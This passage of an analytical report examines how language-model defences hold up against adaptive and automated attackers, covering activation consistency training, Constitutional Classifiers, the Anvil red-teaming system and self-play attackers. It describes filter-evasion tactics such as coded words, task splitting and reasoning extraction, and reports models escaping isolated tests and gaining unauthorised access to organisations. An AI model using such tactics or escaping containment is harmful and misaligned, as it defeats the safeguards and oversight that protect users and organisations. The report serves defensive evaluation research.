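But the team limit that claim to the kinds of attack used in training. Most of the trained attacker's attempts imitated messages from the system itself, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe. Training against a self-play attacker could eliminate that whole family of attacks, as it did for some of them with GPT-Red, but the defence would still be untested against the next family people think of.

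### A trained attacker against defended models

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) reported defences that held up much better. The attacks were fully automated.

Activation consistency training starts from a pair of prompts, a plain harmful request and the same request disguised as a jailbreak. The original model usually refuses the plain one. Training pushes the defended model's internal activity on the jailbreak towards the original model's activity on the plain request:

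$$\text{loss}=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{pairs}}\ \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|\,h_{\theta}(\text{jailbreak})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{start}}(\text{plain})[\ell,t]\,\big\|^2$$

Here h[ℓ, t] is a list of numbers describing the activity in layer ℓ at position t in the text. The sum covers every layer but only about six positions, the formatting marks just before the model's reply. If the activity there matches, the model should start its answer to the disguised request in the same state as its answer to the plain one, and refuse. An older method, bias-augmented consistency training, instead trains the model to write the same text in reply to the jailbreak as the original model wrote in reply to the plain request.

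For jailbreaks, the researchers trained each of five models on about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. They trained a separate attacker, based on a 7B Qwen model, against every version of every model. The attacker could read the target's reply and the judge's score, and revise its attack over five rounds. It ran eight of these sessions per request. The researchers counted a request as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeded.

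The table gives the percentage of about 100 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The fixed attacks were jailbreaks written in advance, apparently one per request. Most of the requests in the adaptive test were new to the attacker.

| Model | Undefended: fixed | Undefended: adaptive | Activation training: fixed | Activation training: adaptive | Output training: fixed | Output training: adaptive |
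|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 94 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0 | 18.4 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 100 | 2.4 | 14 | 51.0 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 88 | 11.2 | 33 | 14.3 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 97 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 15 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would look fairly safe if tested only on the fixed attacks, which succeeded 12.2% of the time. The adaptive attacker broke it on 94% of requests. Some of that gap comes from the number of tries, since 40 independent attempts that each worked 7% of the time would also break about 94% of requests. The paper doesn't separate the effect of more tries from the effect of adapting the attack.

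Comparing defended and undefended models under the same 40-attempt test avoids this problem. In that test, either method reduced the rate for GPT-OSS-20B from 94% to 1%.

People may do better than this attacker did. The defences were trained on jailbreaks from PAIR or in its style, and the attacker started with PAIR-style examples in its prompt, so both drew on the same family of attacks. The attacker was also fairly small and practised on only 15 requests. If a defended model refuses nearly everything the attacker tries at the start, the attacker gets almost no reward to learn from. A 0% success rate could then mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker failed to learn.

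The defended models also lost some general ability. GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, which doesn't measure over-refusal, fell from 83.1% to 75.2% with activation training and to 80.7% with output training.

The prompt-injection results were weaker, and they show more clearly how static tests can mislead. Shah and colleagues gave a smaller trained attacker eight attempts per scenario to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. On Gemma-4-E4B with activation training, fixed injections from the same benchmark worked 2.0% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in at least 96% of scenarios. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did better than activation training against the fixed injections (attack success rates of 27.6% and 39.3%) but worse against the adaptive attacker (57.4% and 37.0%).

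Neither method is self-play, since the training attacks were fixed in advance, but the results are still relevant to it. A defence can learn a good deal from a few fixed attacks if it learns the right thing from them, so an attacker that keeps improving may not always be necessary. However, a defence with a low attack success rate on fixed attacks, which is most of what the small self-play papers report, can still fail almost completely against an attacker that adapts.

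### Filters trained on synthetic attacks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the large human test that comes closest to evaluating self-play training. The defence was a set of filters that check users' messages and the model's replies, and block harmful material. Language models wrote the filters' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and rewrote many of them in the style of known jailbreaks. This isn't self-play, because nobody trained an attacker against the filters. The filters also leave the model itself as easy to jailbreak as before.

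Red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a less restrictive version online for the public to attack, and within about a week four people had got through all eight levels.

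Filters trained on synthetic attacks can hold off motivated people for a long time, though not indefinitely. The target was narrower than in most jailbreak tests, because the filters had to protect only certain dangerous topics and breaking them on one question didn't count as a full success. The red teamers also didn't attack a matching filter trained without the synthetic jailbreaks, so we can't tell whether training on those jailbreaks is why the filters held out so long.

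### What is missing for current models

No published test appears to isolate the effect of self-play training on how well GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or any other current model resists live human attackers. OpenAI's best evidence on human attacks against GPT-5.6 is still the replay of old prompt injections.

A live contest between finished products, such as the Gray Swan competition, wouldn't show how much self-play training helps against human attackers either, because the models differ in many other ways.

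### An experiment that would settle it

The comparison needs two models that are alike except for the self-play. Both should start from the same weights and train for the same time on the same ordinary tasks and safety data. One would also train against an attacker model that learns as it trains, while the other would use that computing time on the best available alternative, such as training on recorded human attacks, because developers have to choose between self-play and those alternatives.

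The result would be much more useful if the test included a third model, trained against a prompted attacker that can test and revise its attacks but whose weights stay fixed. The MAGIC and GPT-Red papers report conflicting findings on whether self-play makes a defender more robust than training against such an attacker does. Tests with live attackers could show which finding holds for human attacks.

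Before anyone attacks them, the models being compared should have about the same refusal rate on legitimate requests. If they are agents, they should also be equally likely to follow legitimate instructions in documents and emails.

The human part of the test could borrow most of its rules from Bartolo and colleagues. The attackers should be new, with none of their earlier attacks in either model's training data. A program should assign them to models at random without revealing which model they got, and they should all get the same time, pay and feedback. They should see the model's replies, and they could read a description of how self-play works without learning whether their own target was trained with it. Some attackers should be experts. Li and colleagues' red teamers, who lacked technical training in biology, found half an hour too short to make much progress on a test of biological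 knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

Tests should also let people hold long conversations and, for prompt injection, choose where to place the attack, neither of which the Gray Swan competition allowed.

The number of attackers depends on how robust the models already are. If people succeed in a share p₁ of sessions against one model and p₂ against the other, a standard formula for the number of sessions needed per model is

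$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

An experiment needs about 200 sessions per model to tell a 20% attack success rate from a 10% one, and about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if a different person runs each session. At half an hour per session, testing both models takes roughly 200 hours for the weaker pair and 2,300 hours for the stronger pair. Even the larger total is less than the time red teamers spent on Anthropic's early filters.

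Testers should report the time to the first success alongside success rates, as in Redwood's experiment, and include people who never succeed in the calculation. Some attackers should come back over several days, because a new defence may stop everyone at first when their usual tricks no longer work, and its advantage could shrink as they learn its weaknesses.

Finally, the trained attacker should attack the same models in the same scenarios. Suppose its success rate falls by 90%, from 40% against the ordinary model to 4% against the self-play model, while the human success rate falls by 50%, from 20% to 10%. The proportional reduction for human attackers would then be a little over half of that for the trained attacker. Developers could use that ratio to help judge how much to discount a score from their own attacker.

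Training an extra model for comparison would be expensive at the scale of GPT-5.6 but not at the scale of Self-RedTeam, whose shorter training runs took only a few hours. People would probably break models that small quite often, so the 200-session version would be enough to look for a difference of ten points.

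## What growing capability gives to defenders and to attackers

OpenAI expects its models to become harder to attack as they become more capable. A better model can become a stronger attacker, which finds more weaknesses for the next model to train against before its release. That model should then be a better opponent for training the next attacker. Wallace and colleagues call this cycle a flywheel for safety. If it works, advances in capability would improve safety rather than outpace it.

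Better models also help people who want to attack them, so the claim depends on which side gains more.

### The case for the flywheel

Much of the cycle has already happened once. OpenAI turned GPT-5.5, which matched the human entrants at writing prompt injections, into GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On its hardest direct-injection benchmark, OpenAI counted one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 Sol as for its best production model from four months earlier.

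The developer also has advantages over an outsider. Few attackers could afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale or see as much of what the defender does. The developer can also attack first and fix a weakness before any customer has lost data, which takes some training time. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so the public can use the more robust model but not GPT-Red.

Nobody has yet demonstrated that a more robust defender produces a stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues expect it to, but it could instead produce a weaker one, because an attacker learns from its successes and would have none against a defender that resists every attack. Training the attacker against older, weaker defenders as well helps, although it may then practise on weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

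### Anvil: using Claude to attack Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, uses Claude to look for ways past the safeguards on other Claude models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, compared Anvil with outsiders the company had previously paid to jailbreak the filters that block help with biological weapons. On the same eight questions and three generations of filters, Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months.

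*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), 智东西's Chinese account of Anthropic's November announcement, describes Anvil as a system that runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, and each session revises its requests after reading the target's replies. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning, so it seems to be a prompted attacker rather than one trained through self-play.

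People found the same task very hard. In one bounty on the biology filters, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

Some of Anvil's lead may come from its tools. It can probe the scores that a filter gives to its requests, whereas an outsider usually learns only whether a request got through. Anvil completed 118 of 124 protected cyberattack tasks, compared with 75 on a similar budget for Anthropic's previous automated system, which lacked such tools.

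In another cyberattack test, outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under the stricter rule that the protected model must carry out every step. This rule makes sense for testing a safeguard, but real attackers have no reason to avoid using a second model.

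Anthropic also measured how far Anvil's attack strategies overlap with people's, a comparison OpenAI hasn't published for GPT-Red. Claude sorted samples of human and Anvil attacks on the biology filters into 54 strategies. Thirty appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human one and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil used 30 of the 48 human strategies, or about 63%.

The strategies that Anvil missed were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. A larger sample of Anvil's attacks might also have included some of them. Still, although Anvil beat people almost everywhere, its attacks lacked more than a third of the strategies people tried, so a defender trained only on those attacks would never have seen these strategies.

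### Turning better models into better defences

Finding jailbreaks helps a defender only if the defender can fix them. Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive versions of a filter that stops models from revealing their hidden reasoning. Extracting that reasoning is a different goal from a jailbreak or a prompt injection. On a fixed set of attacks, the share that the filter missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, so the problem would seem almost solved to anyone relying on a static test.

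The newer filters also helped in the adaptive test, but much less than they did on fixed attacks. Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. The newer filters raised that number from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1, so the attacker needed three to four times as many requests.

In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from actual users, but Anthropic made other changes over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole drop.

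Models can also do some of the work of fixing weaknesses in models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents were improving scores on public benchmarks, and a method that scores well on them could still fail against an attacker that adapts to it.

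A much smaller experiment shows how this can go wrong. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave a GPT-6.1 Sol agent 12 hours to repair a 12B Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. On questions the agent had not used during development, the number of responses judged to give harmful assistance fell from 470 out of 663 to 1. The official Gemma model, with its safety training intact, gave 26.

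But the repaired model refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgements, compared with 8 for the official model and none before the repair. The increase exceeded the experimenters' limit of five percentage points, although the version the agent chose had met that limit during development. Even a capable agent that has been told to avoid over-refusal can make a model safer at the expense of refusing more harmless requests.

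### Does capability make a model robust by itself?

Better understanding alone may do little to make a more capable model harder to attack, judging by the evidence on model size. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organisation FAR AI, found that robustness improved clearly with size in adversarially trained models but little in models trained only on ordinary data.

The attacks in that work, such as adding a few meaningless tokens to a spam email to make a classifier accept it, were much simpler than a persuasive jailbreak. A related paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024), also cautions against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes at a fixed level of computing power. More computing power for either side could change the attack success rate dramatically.

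Giving models more time to think looks more promising. Reasoning models can use more or less computing power to work through a problem before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this amount for two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks in the study. More thinking made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate per sample approached zero. They also found important exceptions and explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

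*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when an attacker could see the reasoning, more thinking consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that a model may write things in its reasoning that it would leave out of its answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

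Part of the benefit of thinking longer depends on keeping the reasoning secret, but Anvil showed that a determined attacker can sometimes extract it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra thinking adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from extra thinking, and differences in model size did not explain the results. If this holds, adversarial training would make a model more robust and also make its thinking time more useful.

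This favors OpenAI's claim, since capability seems to multiply the benefits of adversarial training even though it can't replace it. But the same hypothesis implies that extra thinking should help least against attacks unlike anything in training, which are the ones new human attackers are most likely to invent.

### When the attacker is more capable than the target

Attackers gain from capability as well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using jailbreaks that imitate human red teamers. More capable models were better attackers. The success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the researchers used this relationship to predict how often attacks on a given target would succeed.

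If the relationship holds for newer models, a developer's advantage is greatest on release day, when its model is more capable than most tools attackers can get. The advantage shrinks as better models become available, so a company that keeps a model in service unchanged for a year would face much stronger attackers by the end. The developer can retrain or replace a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

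Panfilov and colleagues' results also make the test of GPT-5.6 harder to interpret. GPT-Red was built from GPT-5.5, an older and generally less capable model than GPT-5.6. Some of GPT-5.6's resistance may therefore come from this capability gap rather than from training on GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker built from GPT-5.6 would provide a fairer test.

Training against a particular target, however, can apparently make up for a large difference in general ability. Shah and colleagues' small attacker jailbroke a larger undefended model on most requests, and KataGo lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. A developer therefore can't assume that its model is safe just because it is smarter than the attacker.

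Outsiders can benefit from better models without anything on the scale of GPT-Red. Scale AI's J2 work showed that capable public models can act as red teamers. In Claudini (2026), research agents improved automated attack methods.

Safeguards on the attacker's own model hinder attacks. According to 智东西, when Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the model behind Anvil, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. This favours developers, who can switch such safeguards off. But an outsider can use an open model with its refusals removed, and this becomes more dangerous as open models improve. Anvil's attacks succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude.

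Recent models seem to have made older jailbreak methods less useful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from repeated attempts that used the model's previous reply to guide the next attempt.

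### What a low failure rate is worth

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct-injection attempts. If attempts were independent, that rate would give about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. At 3.8%, roughly the rate for GPT-Red's indirect injections in the rebuilt competition, 50 attempts would give an 86% chance.

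A sixfold cut in the success rate per try forces an attacker to make about six times as many tries for the same chance of success. Suppose training lowers the rate from 0.3% to 0.05%:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success at 0.3% | Chance of at least one success at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 14% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

This helps a lot against someone who loses their account after 50 failures, but very little against a program that can make 10,000 attempts unnoticed. A machine could realistically be that persistent, since Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task in its hardest cyberattack benchmark.

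Real attempts are not independent, so these percentages are only a guide. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending slight variations of an ineffective prompt will do worse, because a model that resists the first version will probably resist the rest.

Weaknesses may also be concentrated in a few scenarios. Imagine that an attack has a 1% chance of working in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the others. The average rate is still 0.05%, but 1,000 tries in a randomly chosen scenario would succeed at least once only about 5% of the time, not the 39% expected if every scenario had the average rate. An attacker who knew which scenarios were weak and could choose one would almost always succeed within 1,000 tries.

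Large numbers of users create a similar problem even if no attacker tries twice. If agents read a malicious web page a million times and the injection works 0.05% of the time, about 500 attacks will succeed. At six times that rate, about 3,000 would. The lower rate prevents about 2,500 successful attacks, but the remaining 500 still matter because an attacker may need only one success.

### New abilities and unfamiliar environments

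Every new ability also gives attackers a new place to put an attack. For example, when a chatbot is connected to an inbox, a calendar, a web browser or a company's code, attackers can target it through text they write there.

OpenAI's method partly keeps up with new abilities, because the company can turn the tasks that teach them into practice attacks. But its customers will connect agents to systems that none of those tasks resemble. GPT-5.6's weaker scores on some held-out tests suggest that robustness doesn't fully carry over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks. Wallace and colleagues plan to extend GPT-Red's training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

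More capable agents can also do more harm when an attack succeeds. A weakness that is a nuisance in a homework tutor, where an attack might make it write an essay, could be disastrous in an agent with access to a company's payroll. If the failure rate falls to a sixth but the average failure becomes ten times as damaging, expected damage rises by about two thirds.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes misuse that was possible only because the AI could do more than answer questions. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

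### The risk from the attacker itself

A model that excels at breaking other models would be very useful to a criminal. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share. The problem could grow if the method works, because each round of training is supposed to produce a more dangerous attacker that OpenAI must keep secure.

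Keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee that it stays contained, because developers can lose control of what it does during a security test even if nobody steals it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Neither account reports that GPT-Red was involved.

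Someone who stole the attacker model could run it indefinitely without the developer's monitoring. The stolen copy would be most dangerous to older models and to other companies' models, which may never have been trained against its attacks.

Keeping GPT-Red private should delay outsiders who want a comparable tool, but it can't stop them from building one. OpenAI has published the general method, other people found the fake-reasoning attack on their own, and Anvil seems to need no special attack training.

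### Combining training with other defences

To address these limits, OpenAI uses GPT-Red alongside human and outside red teaming, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. Some of these defences address weaknesses that better training would leave in place.

Filters add a second obstacle for an attack that gets past the model. In Anvil's cyberattack tests, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold, which is larger than the sixfold cut OpenAI reports from its training, although the two figures measure different things. Anvil still completed most of the tasks, so the filters mostly delayed the attack.

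Filters can also catch harmful content that is hard to spot in the reply alone. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers exploited this by using innocent words as code. Anthropic has since replaced them with a filter that reads the output together with the input, so it can recognise a harmful answer about "food flavourings" if the conversation shows what the phrase stands for. A filter that reads more context can still refuse too much. Anthropic reports that the updated version of the first system increased refusals by 0.38%.

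One of Anvil's two main strategies was to break a forbidden task into small pieces that each look harmless. A filter that judges one request at a time will struggle to catch this, but monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyse conversations for such patterns and alert the customer's security team, while the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls.

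Monitoring also limits the number of tries. At a failure rate of 0.05% per try, cutting an attacker off after 50 tries instead of 1,000 lowers the chance of success from 39% to 2.5%, without making the model more robust. The attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time and money. Monitoring does much less against an injection on a web page, where each agent may read the text only once. Monitoring can also detect an attack too late to undo the harm.

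Restricted permissions limit what a successful attack can do. If the hiring agent can send email only to its employer, an injected instruction to send candidates' details to a stranger will fail even if the agent tries to obey it. This restriction works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. It also makes the agent less useful, since the agent can't email candidates to invite them to interviews. A compromise is to have a person approve each message to a new address.

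Restricting a model's permissions does little against most jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer itself. For these jailbreaks, the developer has to rely more on the model, the filters and the monitoring.

Human red teams think of strategies that the machine attacker doesn't produce, such as the 18 missing from Anvil's sample, and they can ask whether the designers are testing the right thing. Government red teamers found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment. It makes sense to have people look for new kinds of attack and leave the thousands of variations to a machine.

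Adding layers of defense can give a false sense of security if the layers fail together. Suppose an injection fools the model 1% of the time and a filter misses 10% of successful attacks. Only 0.1% of attempts get past both if the failures are independent, but the rate stays close to 1% if whatever fools the model also fools the filter. An adaptive attacker will search for attacks that get past both, so developers need to test the whole system, as Anthropic does with Anvil, rather than multiply the failure rates of its parts.
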